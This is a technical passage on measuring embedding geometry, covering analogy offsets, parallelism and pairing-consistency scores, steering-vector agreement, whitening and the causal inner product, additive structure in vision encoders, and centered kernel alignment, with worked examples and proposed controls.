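The mean cancels in the offset a\* − a but remains in b, so the landing point, b + a\* − a, also contains it. Suppose the mean is (10, 0, 0), b is (10, 0, 1) and the offset is (0, 1, 0). The landing point is (10, 1, 1), and its cosine with b is 0.995 before centering and 0.707 after. When embeddings lie in a cone, the starting word b therefore looks like an almost perfect answer even though it doesn't include the offset.

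Fournier, Dupoux and Dunbar (2020), in *Analogies minus analogy test*, split the score of the correct answer b\* into three terms. With o_a = a\* − a and o_b = b\* − b, and leaving out the division by lengths, the score is

(b + o_a) · b\* = b · b\* + o_a · o_b + o_a · b

The term b · b\* measures how similar the two words in the pair are, and a large shared mean adds about ‖μ‖² to it. Only o_a · o_b measures whether the offsets agree, and the shared mean does not affect it. In word2vec vectors, Fournier and colleagues found that b · b\* was the largest term, while the agreement between offsets was positive but almost always smaller.

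The same algebra shows how parallel the offsets must be for the method to work. If all words have length 1, the landing point is closer to b\* than to b only when

o_a · o_b > 1 − b · b\*

The right-hand side equals half the squared length of o_b. If the two offsets are equally long, their cosine must therefore exceed 0.5, so the angle between them must be below 60 degrees. This threshold applies to any vectors of length 1, whether or not the researcher centered them first. Fournier and colleagues measured average offset cosines ranging from 0.03 to 0.30 for four types of relation.

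#### Baselines without the offset

The results in *Issues in evaluating semantic spaces using word analogies* (Linzen, 2016) fit this threshold. When the method could return any word in the vocabulary, it returned b in 93% of cases and a\* in 5%. Most studies avoid this problem by excluding a, a\* and b from the possible answers. But if b is "scream", the nearest remaining word is likely to be "screaming", so the method can find the right answer without a consistent offset.

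Linzen proposed several baselines to measure how often this happens:

- *Only b* returns the nearest neighbor of b.
- *Ignore a* returns the word closest to a\* + b.
- *Add opposite* moves from b in the wrong direction, to b − (a\* − a).
- *Reverse* swaps the two sides of the problem, so that the answer is b instead of b\*.

The table gives average accuracy in three skip-gram spaces, which differ in how many words on each side of a word counted as its context during training. The baseline figures come from subtracting the reported gains from the accuracy of the offset method.

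| Context words on each side | Offset method | Ignore a | Only b |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.53 | 0.12 | 0.11 |
| 5 | 0.60 | 0.31 | 0.24 |
| 10 | 0.58 | 0.32 | 0.25 |

The space with the lowest accuracy gains the most from the offset, so it provides the best evidence for consistent offsets, even though comparing accuracies alone would rank it last.

The baselines also vary widely between relations. For plurals in the middle space, the nearest neighbor of b was correct 70% of the time, and moving in the wrong direction was still correct 45% of the time. An analogy test on plurals therefore mostly shows that singular and plural forms lie close together.

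Reversing a problem only changes the sign of the offset, so it should not affect accuracy if the test measures offsets alone. But accuracy fell by 0.11 on average, and from 0.69 to 0.17 for US cities and their states. Part of that drop occurred because many cities share a state, so their offsets can't all be the same. Capitals and countries match one to one, yet accuracy for the common capitals fell from 0.90 to 0.53. Across relations, the change in accuracy after reversal had a correlation of 0.72 with the change in the *only b* baseline, which suggests that much of the drop came from differences in how crowded the words' neighborhoods are.

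Centering would probably not solve this problem. It removes the part of b · b\* that comes from the shared mean, but "scream" and "screaming" would still be close because their meanings are similar. Directly measuring the cosine between offsets avoids both effects.

### Why shuffled pairs are the right control

Fournier and colleagues call their direct measure the *offset concentration score*. For N word pairs with offsets scaled to length 1, ô₁ to ô_N, it is

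OCS = (1 / (N(N − 1))) Σᵢ Σ_{j≠i} ôᵢ · ôⱼ

The parallelism score for a set of word pairs, the average cosine between their offsets, can be high even if the words in each pair are unrelated, because all the offsets run from one group of words to another. Suppose the average country and the average capital are 10 apart, and the words in each group scatter around their average with a total variance of 50. If we pair countries and capitals at random, the dot product of two offsets averages 10² = 100, and the squared length of an offset averages 100 + 50 + 50 = 200. The score is therefore about 100/200 = 0.5, although moving from "France" along the average offset leads no closer to "Paris" than to "Beijing".

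The control is to keep the start words in place, shuffle the end words and recompute the score. If the offsets of the correct pairs in the example have a total variance of only 25, their score is about 100/125, or 0.8. The difference between 0.8 and 0.5 is the evidence for "capital of".

Fournier and colleagues ran this comparison on word2vec vectors with the Bigger Analogy Test Set, which has 40 relations of 50 word pairs each. The first three rows give offset concentration scores.

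| Pairs | Inflection | Derivation | World knowledge | Word meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real pairs | 0.295 | 0.156 | 0.198 | 0.031 |
| Same words, shuffled pairs | 0.111 | 0.088 | 0.170 | 0.015 |
| Random start words | 0.090 | 0.075 | 0.204 | 0.069 |
| Pairing consistency of real pairs | 0.851 | 0.679 | 0.559 | 0.539 |

For world knowledge, such as capitals and animal sounds, shuffling the pairs barely reduces the score, and replacing the start words with random words raises it slightly. For inflection, such as singular and plural, shuffling removes more than half of the score. When both words in each pair are random, the score is 0, so the word2vec vectors don't produce parallel offsets unless the start words or the end words form a group.

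The last row gives the *pairing consistency score*, which turns this control into a single number:

1. Compute the cosines between all pairs of real offsets.
2. Shuffle the end words so that no real pair remains, and compute the cosines between the shuffled offsets.
3. Find the probability that a randomly chosen real cosine is higher than a randomly chosen shuffled one. This is the area under the ROC curve, a standard measure of how well two distributions separate.
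4. Repeat with 50 shuffles and average the results.

A score of 0.5 means the real pairs are no more parallel than shuffled ones, and 1 means the two groups are completely separated. By this measure, word2vec encodes inflection well and most world knowledge only weakly.

Changing the measure also changes which model looks best. Numberbatch, a set of word vectors that includes information from a knowledge graph, solved 36% of the inflection analogies, compared with 69% for word2vec. But its pairing consistency for inflection was higher, at 0.924 compared with 0.851 for word2vec.

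Shuffling gives a fair baseline, but it doesn't remove the effect of a rogue dimension. Suppose the cosines between real offsets are all near 0.3, while a dominant coordinate splits the shuffled cosines about evenly between −0.99 and 0.99. Pairing consistency would be about 0.5, and we would miss the real regularity. Fournier and colleagues do not report standardized scores, so the low pairing consistency of GPT-2's vocabulary vectors (0.651 for inflection) could reflect weak relations, high-variance coordinates or both.

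### The parallelism score in neuroscience

Neuroscientists use the parallelism score to test whether a brain region encodes a variable in the same way in different situations. *Compositional generalization through abstract representations in human and artificial neural networks* (Ito, Klinger and colleagues, 2022) credits the score to a 2020 study of the hippocampus and prefrontal cortex by Bernardi and colleagues.

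In the experiment by Ito and colleagues, people in a brain scanner followed instructions that each combined one of four logic rules, one of four sensory rules and one of four motor rules, giving 64 combinations. To score the difference between two logic rules, such as "both" and "either", the researchers subtracted the activity pattern for one from the pattern for the other in each of the 16 combinations of sensory and motor rules. The score is the mean cosine between pairs of these 16 offsets. The printed formula divides the sum by 16 rather than by 240, the number of ordered pairs of different offsets. This is probably a slip, since it would allow scores of up to 15.

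In the brain regions with significant results, the average scores were 0.15 for sensory rules, 0.22 for logic rules and 0.29 for motor rules. Ito and colleagues tested significance by shuffling the rule labels 1,000 times. Shuffling keeps all the original activity patterns, so a brain location with very high variance would widen the null distribution as well as affect the real score. This protects the significance test from such a location, but it doesn't make scores from different regions comparable. They do not describe scaling the locations to equal variance.

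Shuffling the labels also breaks up the two groups being compared, so a significant result could mean only that the patterns for "both" and "either" are separated. If the logic rule adds the same vector in every combination, correctly matched offsets should also be more parallel than offsets between mismatched combinations. Fournier and colleagues used this comparison as their control.

Ito and colleagues also trained small neural networks on the same task and found a correlation of 0.88 between the parallelism score and performance on unseen combinations. Both increased during training, so the correlation is weak evidence that one caused the other.

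### Parallelism scores in language models

*Abstract representational geometry supports inference in large language models* (Zeng and Wang, 2026) applied the score to Llama and Qwen models. In the task, the model reads one of four nonsense words, such as "baf" or "teq", and answers "left" or "right". Two hidden sets of rules alternate without warning, and each switch reverses the correct answer for all four words. A model that infers the switch from one error can immediately answer the other three words correctly.

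Zeng and Wang averaged the models' vectors in each of eight conditions, defined by the rule set, the response and the reward. They scored all 35 ways of dividing these conditions into two groups of four. In sessions where a model inferred the switch, the two rule sets differed along a more consistent direction than in other sessions.

#### Choosing the best pairing

Ito and colleagues paired patterns according to the design of their task. For each division, Zeng and Wang instead tried all 24 ways of matching the four conditions in one group with the four in the other, and kept the highest score.

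Taking the maximum raises the score, especially when one direction dominates. In the extreme case, the eight condition averages lie along a line, so every offset points in one of two opposite directions. Of the 35 divisions, 14 then score exactly 1, 20 score 0 and one scores −1/3. The average is 0.39, whatever the conditions mean. If the pairs were fixed in advance, the expected score for conditions in random order would be 0.

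Real data won't be this extreme, but the way the vectors were prepared could allow a milder version. Zeng and Wang joined the vectors from all the middle layers, divided the result by its length and optionally kept only the principal components needed to explain 95% of the variance. If the leading component alone explained more than 95%, this step would put all the conditions on a line. They mention standardizing coordinates for the classifiers but not for the parallelism score.

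One of their models is Llama-3.1-8B. An earlier study of this model found that the leading component accounted for 91% of the variance, even with the first position excluded. That study used tokens from ordinary text, while Zeng and Wang read the vectors at one particular point in each trial. The variance may be spread more evenly there, so the size of the problem in their data is unknown.

#### A null that removes the dominant coordinate

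Zeng and Wang's null for the parallelism score shuffles the coordinates separately in each condition. This moves a rogue dimension to a different position in each condition, so the cosines between offsets fall close to 0. Eight conditions on a line would score 0.39 on average, well above the null's score of about 0. A score above the null therefore shows that the conditions vary along some of the same directions, but not that any particular variable has a consistent offset.

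The shuffled-pair control doesn't work for this version of the score because the maximum over all 24 matchings is the same however we shuffle the pairs. To use the control, the researcher would first need to fix the matching, for instance by pairing conditions that have the same response and reward.

The comparison between sessions with and without inference is better evidence, because both groups go through the same calculation. But larger models inferred the switch more often, so the groups contain different mixes of models, and rogue dimensions vary between models. Comparing sessions within each model would avoid this problem.

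Zeng and Wang also trained models directly to make these offsets parallel, and sessions with inference became 2.7 times as common. This result doesn't depend on the null, because the outcome is the models' behavior. It supports a link between geometry and inference but doesn't show that the original models' scores were accurate.

#### Offsets between concepts

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) use the score differently in *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction*. They gave models several descriptions paired with matching words, followed by a new description, such as "Earth's natural satellite". They then took the vector from which the model predicts the word and tested whether the offset between two concepts stays the same when the examples change. Offsets suit this test because subtracting one concept's vector from another's cancels any shift that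 a set of examples applies equally to all concepts.

Xu and colleagues note that cosine similarity is sensitive to outliers, and they used Spearman's correlation as their main measure for comparing concepts. They give the details of the parallelism score in a supplement, so readers can't tell from the main paper whether that score is similarly protected from outliers.

They also used offsets as scales. For example, the offset from "ant" to "whale" gives a scale for the size of animals. Scores on such scales had a median rank correlation of 0.82 with human ratings across 52 combinations of category and feature. If v is the scale and a concept's vector x is the mean μ plus a remainder r, then

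x · v = μ · v + r · v

When concepts are ranked by their projections, the mean adds the same amount to every score, so it can't change the order. A cosine also divides each score by the length of x, which depends on the mean, so the order can change. A high-variance coordinate can affect both measures. The human ratings provide an outside check that most parallelism scores lack.

### Agreement among steering differences

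Researchers add a steering vector to a model's hidden states to change its behavior. In *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) studied a common method that computes this vector by averaging offsets. For each training prompt, they took the hidden state at the answer token when the answer matched the desired behavior and subtracted the hidden state there when it did not. They then averaged these differences to get the steering vector.

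In tests of 36 behaviors in Llama-2-7B-Chat, with 250 training prompts for each, steering worked better and backfired on fewer prompts for behaviors whose activation differences had higher cosines with the steering vector. Overall, steering changed the model's preference in the wrong direction on about a third of the prompts, and the share for individual behaviors ranged from 3% to 50%.

This agreement is almost the same measure as the parallelism score. Fournier and colleagues prove that for N offsets of length 1, the average cosine with their mean direction is

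√(1/N + ((N − 1)/N) × OCS)

For steering differences of similar length, the two measures therefore contain the same information on different scales. With 250 differences, an agreement of 0.5 corresponds to a parallelism score of about 0.25. Even unrelated differences would have an agreement of about 0.06 with 250 differences, or 0.14 with 50, because each difference contributes to the mean.

Steering differences are therefore just as exposed to high-variance directions. For example, the answer in many prompts is A or B, so each difference includes the change from one letter to the other. Suppose the letter contributes a squared length of 4 and the behavior a squared length of 1, in perpendicular directions. If A is the matching answer in half of the prompts, the letter's contributions cancel on average, and the parallelism score is 1/5 = 0.2. If A is the matching answer in 90% of the prompts,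 the score rises to (0.64 × 4 + 1)/5 = 0.71, even though the behavior's direction is equally consistent in both cases.

Braun and colleagues describe neither standardized scores nor a shuffled-pair control. Shuffling needs a different interpretation here, because the steering vector is the average matching vector minus the average non-matching vector, which is the same however we pair the prompts. Steering requires the two groups to be separated, but not a consistent offset for each prompt.

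The other predictor, which doesn't depend on the pairs, is the distance between the two groups' averages along the steering direction, divided by their typical standard deviation. Greater separation also predicted better steering. But the steering direction comes from raw differences, so a rogue dimension could tilt it and make the separation look larger or smaller.

*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025), a thesis on the same experiments, attributes unreliable steering to behaviors that a single direction can't represent well. That may be right, but low raw agreement doesn't establish it, because an unrelated coordinate can make the raw cosine negative even when a consistent direction is present, as in the first pair of offsets in the earlier example. Steering is a good test of this. If standardized agreement predicted steering success better than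 raw agreement did, the raw scores would have been missing consistent directions.

### A procedure for testing offsets

The following steps cover the main ways in which a parallelism score can mislead.

1. Use the labels to fix the pairs before examining the vectors, and put each vector in only one pair. Offsets that share an endpoint have a cosine of about 0.5 even if the vectors are unrelated and equally variable.
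2. Compute the score on raw offsets and again after dividing each coordinate by its standard deviation. Take the standard deviations from a separate reference sample of vectors. The offsets' own standard deviations would exaggerate agreement, because a coordinate in which all the offsets agree has a standard deviation near zero.
3. Split the score into coordinates in the same way as the mean cosine earlier, using pairs of offsets instead of pairs of tokens. Also report each coordinate's average share of the offsets' squared length, because a coordinate whose sign varies can have a small average contribution while making up most of each offset's length.
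4. Keep the start vectors in place, shuffle the end vectors and recompute both scores many times. Report the real scores next to the shuffled distributions. Four pairs have only 24 possible arrangements, so the p-value can't be lower than about 0.04. Eight pairs have 40,320.
5. Use whitening only with a large external reference sample, because whitening a small set of vectors on itself makes offsets with no shared endpoint perpendicular, as shown earlier. The same caution applies to the causal inner product, a related way of comparing concept directions.

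| Raw score | Standardized score | Compared with shuffled pairs | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | Clearly higher | The relation has a consistent offset |
| High | High | About the same | The two groups lie apart, but there is no evidence for the relation between individual pairs |
| High | Low | Either | A few high-variance coordinates supply the agreement |
| Low | High | Clearly higher | High-variance coordinates hide a consistent offset |

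When the raw and standardized scores disagree, the contributions from step 3 show which coordinates are responsible. The researcher can then check whether those coordinates encode the attribute or something else, such as word frequency. The researcher can also estimate the average offset from some of the pairs and test whether it separates the start and end vectors of the remaining pairs.

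## Testing orthogonality and additive structure under whitening

The parallelism score compares offsets for one attribute, but researchers also make claims about how different attributes relate. For example, they claim that the directions for gender and language are orthogonal (perpendicular), or that the vector for a picture of a red square is the sum of a "red" part and a "square" part. Whitening makes almost any two directions look orthogonal, whether or not they are meaningful, but it often lowers scores for additive structure because a few strong directions can no longer account for most of the score.

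### Why training doesn't settle the angles

Whether two directions are orthogonal depends on the inner product, the rule that defines lengths and angles. The ordinary (Euclidean) dot product is one choice. Others have the form uᵀMv, where M is a symmetric matrix that gives every nonzero vector a positive squared length.

Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, point out that a language model's training objective doesn't favor any of these choices. The model scores each word by h · w, where h is the final contextual embedding and w is the word's output vector. If we multiply every w by an invertible matrix T and every h by (Tᵀ)⁻¹, all the scores stay the same, and so do the model's predictions. But the angles can change. With T = [[1, 1], [0, 1]], the perpendicular directions (1, 0) and (0, 1) become (1, 0) and (1,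 1), which have a cosine of 0.71. Anyone who claims that two directions are orthogonal therefore needs a reason to prefer one version's angles.

### The causal inner product

Park, Choe and Veitch base their choice on which concepts can vary independently. They call such concepts *causally separable*. Gender and language are separable because "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" cover all four combinations. English-to-French and English-to-Russian are not, because a word can't change into both languages at once. Park, Choe and Veitch represent each concept by a direction v, the average difference between the output vectors of word pairs such as "king" and "queen".

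A *causal inner product* is one that makes the directions of causally separable concepts orthogonal. The argument for a specific formula is as follows, where C is the covariance matrix of the output vectors.

1. Adding a steering vector s to h changes the log-odds of "queen" over "king" by s · (w("queen") − w("king")). The steering vector for concept A should leave every separable concept B alone, so s_A · v_B = 0.
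2. If the inner product with matrix M is causal, s_A = Mv_A meets this requirement, because v_AᵀMv_B = 0.
3. Park, Choe and Veitch assume that the scores s_A · w and s_B · w are uncorrelated across the vocabulary. Learning that a random vocabulary word is French, for example, tells us little about whether it refers to a man or a woman. The covariance of these scores is s_AᵀCs_B, so v_AᵀMCMv_B = 0.
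4. If M = C⁻¹, then MCM is also C⁻¹, and steps 2 and 3 impose the same condition.

The resulting product, v_AᵀC⁻¹v_B, is the ordinary dot product after whitening with the vocabulary's covariance matrix. Other solutions exist, because M has d(d + 1)/2 free entries and orthogonality imposes at most d(d − 1)/2 constraints. Park, Choe and Veitch have no principle for choosing among them. But according to their theorem, the inverse covariance makes the separable directions orthogonal whichever solution is right, and only the relative lengths remain arbitrary. The theorem requires as many mutually separable concepts as coordinates, or 4,096 in the model they test.

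The derivation also shows that the causal cosine between two concepts is the correlation between their scores across the vocabulary. Park, Choe and Veitch check their assumption by plotting these scores for all 32,000 vocabulary entries, and find them uncorrelated for separable concepts. But this correlation is the causal cosine they had already computed, so the check adds no independent evidence.

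The same applies to the steering experiment. Adding the gender vector to contexts such as "Long live the" raised "queen" relative to "king" and hardly changed "King" relative to "king". The change in "King" relative to "king" is proportional to s_A · (w("King") − w("king")), which is another causal inner product and is the same in every context. The experiment does give this product a practical meaning, since a value near zero means that steering one concept hardly changes the other.

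#### Output vectors and contextual embeddings need opposite corrections

Whitening the output vectors multiplies them by C^(−1/2). To keep the model's scores unchanged, we have to multiply the contextual embeddings by C^(1/2). If one coordinate has a standard deviation of 5 across the vocabulary and is uncorrelated with the others, its values shrink by a factor of 5 in the output vectors and grow by a factor of 5 in the contextual embeddings. *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (Nguyen and Leng, 2025) gives two options for differences between contextual embeddings, which are to multiply them by C^(1/2) or leave them unchanged.

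Whitening a layer's contextual embeddings with their own covariance matrix is therefore a different operation, and the argument for the causal inner product doesn't justify it. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) also stress in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* that the theory covers only the last layer, where h · w gives the model's scores.

### Results for LLaMA-2 and Gemma

Park, Choe and Veitch tested 27 concepts in LLaMA-2-7B, including verb forms, plurals, gender, capitalization, word frequency and translation between languages, using between 4 and 63 word pairs for each concept. Word pairs are a noisy way to define a concept. For example, the French word "est" is also a piece of the English word "estuary", and Nguyen and Leng note that "king" and "queen" can be neighboring playing cards as well as words that differ in gender.

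For 26 of the 27 concepts, the concept's word pairs aligned much better than random word pairs with a direction estimated from the concept's other pairs. The exception was the relation between a thing and its part, such as "bus" and "seats". Most concepts were nearly orthogonal under the causal inner product, though the inner products were higher among the verb concepts and among the language pairs.

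| Model | Euclidean inner product | Causal inner product |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-7B | Most separable concepts are nearly orthogonal, but word frequency overlaps with many of them | Word frequency overlaps much less, and English-to-French overlaps more with other pairs that include French |
| Gemma-2B | No clear relation to meaning | Separable concepts are nearly orthogonal |

Park, Choe and Veitch show these comparisons as heat maps of absolute values and give no averages, so the size of the improvement is unclear.

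Some of the high values are unavoidable. Six of the verb concepts are the pairwise differences between four verb forms, such as "add", "adds", "adding" and "added". If every concept used the same verbs, those six directions would lie in a three-dimensional space, where at most three can be mutually orthogonal under any inner product. English-to-French also ends where French-to-German begins, and a shared endpoint alone can produce a cosine of about −0.5. The overlap between capitalization and most of the language pairs is better evidence that the inner product reflects meaning, because those concepts share no endpoint and German capitalizes all nouns while English and French do not.

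Park, Choe and Veitch suggest that the Euclidean inner product fails in Gemma because the model uses the same vectors for input and output, which makes the origin meaningful. But the origin cancels when we subtract one word's vector from another's, so unequal variances seem a more likely cause. For LLaMA-2, they suggest that initialization or some side effect of training kept the covariance fairly even.

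Even without whitening, near-orthogonality may not show that concepts are unrelated. In *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models*, Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues (2024) also describe nearly orthogonal directions for unrelated concepts in LLaMA-2 under the Euclidean inner product. But in their simulations, concepts tended to become nearly orthogonal when there were enough dimensions, whether or not they depended on each other.

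### How whitening makes random directions orthogonal

Lee and colleagues note in their survey that two findings from 2024 weakened the claims about causal separability: random concepts are nearly orthogonal in high-dimensional spaces, and whitening can make random vectors nearly orthogonal too. They cite *The Geometry of Feelings and Nonsense in Large Language Models* (Golechha and Nandi, 2024) and a longer version with proofs, *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* (Golechha, Bushnaq and Nandi, 2024).

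These authors reran experiments from a follow-up to the word-pair study, *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, which represents categories such as "animal" and "mammal" as vectors. They kept the original code and made three substitutions:

- categories of about 100 unrelated words each, such as "toaster", "penguin" and "cactus"
- categories of emotion words, including joy and sadness
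- a random, untrained matrix of output vectors

Unrelated words, an untrained matrix and emotion categories all gave the same orthogonality as the animal categories. The first two are convincing controls because neither contains any conceptual structure. The emotion test is weaker because Golechha and colleagues expected joy and sadness to point in opposite directions, but both categories consist of emotion words, and opposites often appear in similar contexts.

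#### The typical cosine of random directions

The squared coordinates of a unit vector in d dimensions add up to 1, so each averages 1/d if the direction is random. The squared cosine between two random directions also averages 1/d, so a typical cosine has a magnitude of about 1/√d. This is 0.022 for Gemma-2B's 2,048 dimensions and 0.016 for LLaMA-2-7B's 4,096. In 4,096 dimensions, about 95% of random cosines lie between −0.031 and 0.031. 27 random directions form 351 pairs, and we would expect about one of those pairs to have a cosine above 0.047 in absolute value. Cosines this small all look like zero on a color scale that runs up to 1.

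Cosines between random vectors are larger before whitening because the vectors vary much more along some directions than others. If the participation ratio is large, the typical cosine between random centered vectors is about 1 divided by its square root, so a ratio of 100 gives a cosine of about 0.1. Whitening raises the ratio to the dimension d, which lowers the typical cosine to 0.016, even though whitening uses no information about concepts.

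For the whole vocabulary, this level follows from whitening alone. Let the columns of Z be the N whitened output vectors, so that ZZᵀ = N · I. The matrix ZᵀZ contains every dot product, and its squared entries have the same sum as those of ZZᵀ, which is N²d. The average squared dot product is therefore d, and the average squared length is also d. Relative to the average squared length, the root-mean-square dot product is √d/d, or 1/√d, for any output vectors with an invertible covariance matrix. Because whitening guarantees this low average, only differences between pairs can be evidence of what the model learned.

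Golechha and colleagues argue that causal products must be clearly smaller than 1/√d to count as evidence of orthogonality. This test is probably too strict in practice, because estimating a direction from a few dozen word pairs can introduce errors of about that size. A contrast between separable and inseparable concepts is easier to measure.

#### Nested categories and the reply

The follow-up paper predicts that v("animal") is orthogonal to v("mammal") − v("animal"). *Intricacies of Feature Geometry* shows why made-up categories can also satisfy this. Suppose whitening has made the vectors of six letters perpendicular, each with length 1. Call a, b and c "bleggs", and call a alone a "lant". The average blegg vector is (a + b + c)/3, and its dot product with a is 1/3, which is also its own squared length. The difference between the lant and the average blegg is therefore orthogonal to the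 average blegg. (The printed example adds the letters instead of averaging them, which gives −2 for this relation, but averaging repairs it.)

According to Lee and colleagues, Park's group responded to the objection by showing that the cosine between v("mammal") − v("animal") and v("animal") is close to zero. If an unrelated random vector r of the same length as v("mammal") replaced v("animal"), the cosine would be about −0.71. Lee and colleagues answer that v("mammal") · r is close to zero in high dimensions, so the contrast mostly reflects r's nonzero length.

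Their answer explains the result for the random vector, but not the zero cosine for the real category. The letter example suggests that shared words could produce it, because every mammal in the sample is also in the animal category. A fairer control would replace "animal" with a made-up category that contains the same mammals and an equal number of other random words. If that also gives a cosine near zero, the result doesn't depend on the meaning of "animal".

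### A fair control for orthogonality

Random concepts should go through the same calculation as real ones. For each real concept, we can draw as many random word pairs from the vocabulary as the concept has, average their differences, apply the same whitening and compute the cosines. Repeating this many times shows how close to zero the cosines are by chance.

A control for this test is to randomly swap the start and end word in some of the pairs, which keeps the same words but removes most of the concept's direction from the average difference. Shuffling the end words, the control for the parallelism score, doesn't work here because it leaves each concept's average difference unchanged.

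Noise can also make concepts look orthogonal when they aren't. Suppose two concepts have a true cosine of 0.5, and each word-pair difference is the concept's direction, with length 1, plus independent noise with a squared length of 9. Averaging n pairs reduces the noise's squared length to 9/n, so the measured cosine is 0.5/(1 + 9/n). This is 0.44 with 63 pairs but only 0.15 with 4. A concept with no consistent direction would look orthogonal to nearly every other concept. We can check for this by estimating each direction twice, from separate halves of its word pairs. If the two halves disagree, a low cosine with another concept is weak evidence that the concepts are orthogonal.

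The control also needs concepts that should overlap, preferably ones that share no group of words. Without them, near-zero values can't support a claim of separability. *When Language Representations Interact* (2026), which studies how languages affect each other inside a model, still interprets near-zero causal products as a sign of approximate separability. Its interpretation of larger values as a sign of association is easier to defend, because at 4,096 dimensions a causal cosine of 0.2 is about 13 times the typical random value.

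### Measuring additive structure

A representation is additive if each vector is a sum of parts, one for each concept. Researchers can test this on a grid of inputs that covers every combination, such as every shape in every color. They center the vectors and estimate the part for "red" as the average of all vectors for red inputs. The usual score is

R² = 1 − Σ ‖z − (sum of its parts)‖² / Σ ‖z‖²

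where z is a centered vector and both sums run over the inputs. A score of 1 means that the parts reproduce every vector exactly.

The overall R² is the average of the R² values along each principal component, weighted by that component's variance. Raw R² can therefore be high because one high-variance component is additive, even if the others are not. Whitening gives every component equal weight.

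For example, let a be 1 for squares and −1 for circles, and let b be 1 for red and −1 for blue. Suppose an encoder represents each picture as (10a, ab). The first coordinate depends only on shape. The second depends on the combination of shape and color, so no sum of a shape part and a color part can reproduce it. An additive model therefore has an R² of 1 on the first coordinate and 0 on the second.

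| Version | Variances | R² |
|---|---|---|
| Raw | 100 and 1 | 0.99 |
| Whitened | 1 and 1 | 0.50 |

The raw score suggests almost perfect additive structure even though a linear classifier can't decode the color from these vectors at all, and whitening reveals this problem.

Even an R² of 0.50 would be easy to misread without a baseline. A grid with one vector for each combination of k concepts, each with n values, has nᵏ − 1 independent patterns of variation, and the additive model can fit k(n − 1) of them. For random vectors, R² averages k(n − 1)/(nᵏ − 1), which is 2/3 for this 2 × 2 grid and 0.18 for two concepts with ten values each. Whitening a small set of vectors using its own covariance gives every pair the same cosine and fixes R² at exactly the average for random vectors.

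Permuting the labels gives a baseline that requires no assumptions about random vectors. Lee and colleagues describe a 2025 study by Guo and colleagues that randomly reassigned attributes such as age and occupation to embeddings. The real assignments showed stronger additive structure than the permuted ones. For a whitened score, the permuted data should be whitened in the same way.

### Additive structure in vision encoders

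Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2026), in *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models*, used a whitened R² to prevent a few dominant directions from inflating the score. They first projected the vectors onto the directions that linear classifiers use to recognize the concepts. This keeps whitening from magnifying directions that carry only noise or background.

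The test covered the CLIP, SigLIP and DINO families of image encoders on three datasets that combine concepts systematically. One of these, dSprites, varies shape, orientation, size, color and two position coordinates. The whitened R² was between 0.4 and 0.6, compared with 0.12 to 0.42 for a random baseline. Every model scored above the baseline on each dataset, but these encoders are far from fully additive. The two ranges overlap slightly, so a score of 0.4 is hard to interpret without the baseline for its own dataset.

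Uselis and colleagues then trained linear classifiers on 10% of the combinations and tested them on combinations they had not seen. Encoders with a higher R² were more accurate, and a randomly initialized encoder scored low on both measures. The two measures aren't fully independent, because the projection for R² uses the same classifiers. The correlation also appeared when text descriptions served as the classifiers, so it doesn't depend on one way of training them.

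They also measured orthogonality and found that directions for different concepts had an average cosine of about 0.09 to 0.12 in the trained encoders and 0.32 in the randomly initialized one. The untrained encoder was therefore less orthogonal than the trained ones, unlike the untrained output matrix in the language-model experiments. This is evidence that training changed the geometry, but it could have done so just by spreading variance over more directions. In a space with about 100 effective directions, random directions would also have a typical cosine of 0.1. Comparing the concept directions with random directions in the same trained encoder would test whether this spread alone explains the result.

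For concepts with two values, Uselis and colleagues prove that embeddings must be additive and have concept directions that are orthogonal under the Euclidean inner product if classifiers trained on different subsets all generalize to every combination and give the same probabilities. The proof relies on gradient descent finding the boundary with the largest margin. That margin is a Euclidean distance, which whitening would change. The appropriate inner product therefore depends on the claim being tested, and a result under the causal inner product can't confirm this theorem.

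### Which results to trust after whitening

Whitening tends to push cosines between unrelated directions towards zero. This makes it easier to support claims that require a low cosine. It also removes any increase in cosine due to a few dominant directions, which may have supported claims that require a high one.

| Claim | Effect of whitening | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Separable concepts are orthogonal | Can manufacture the result | Random concepts with the same number of word pairs |
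| A subcategory's difference from its parent is orthogonal to the parent | Can manufacture the result through shared words | A made-up parent that contains the same subcategory |
| Two concepts overlap | Strengthens the evidence if the overlap survives | Random concepts, and no shared word groups |
| Word pairs share a direction | Strengthens the evidence if the agreement survives | Held-out pairs and shuffled pairs |
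| A representation is additive | Strengthens the evidence if R² stays high | Permuted labels, with the covariance from a large sample |

An exactly additive representation stays additive under any linear map, so whitening can't lower a perfect R². When whitening lowers a high raw score, the separate scores for each principal component show why. The raw score overstates the additive structure if the weak components carry a concept but aren't additive, while the whitened score understates it if those components carry only noise.

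## Comparing whole representation spaces

Researchers also compare entire spaces to see whether two layers, models or languages arrange the same inputs in the same way. Each measure below reduces this comparison to one number. A shared mean has little effect on most of these measures, but a dominant direction can determine some of them almost completely.

| Measure | What it compares | Can a shared mean drive it? | Can a dominant direction drive it? |
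|---|---|---|---|
| Centered kernel alignment (CKA) | Dot products between all pairs of inputs | No | Yes |
| Representational similarity analysis (RSA) | Distances between all pairs of inputs | Only with cosine distance | Yes |
| Per-neuron correlation | The values of each coordinate | No | Only if it involves many coordinates |
| Clustering after projection | Groups of vectors in the top components | No | Yes, because it decides which directions remain |
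| Nearest-neighbor overlap | The closest vectors to each vector | Somewhat, with cosine | Much less, in a large sample |

### Centered kernel alignment

*Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues, 2019) proposed CKA for comparing neural networks. It needs vectors for the same n inputs in both spaces, but the spaces can have different numbers of coordinates. The linear version has three steps.

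1. Center each space on its own mean.
2. In each space, compute the dot product of every pair of inputs. This gives two n × n matrices.
3. Treat each matrix as one long vector and compute the cosine between the two.

The result is 1 when the spaces are identical apart from rotation and overall scale. Without step 1, any narrow cone would give a matrix of nearly equal positive numbers, and two unrelated cones with a mean cosine of 0.99 would score above 0.999.

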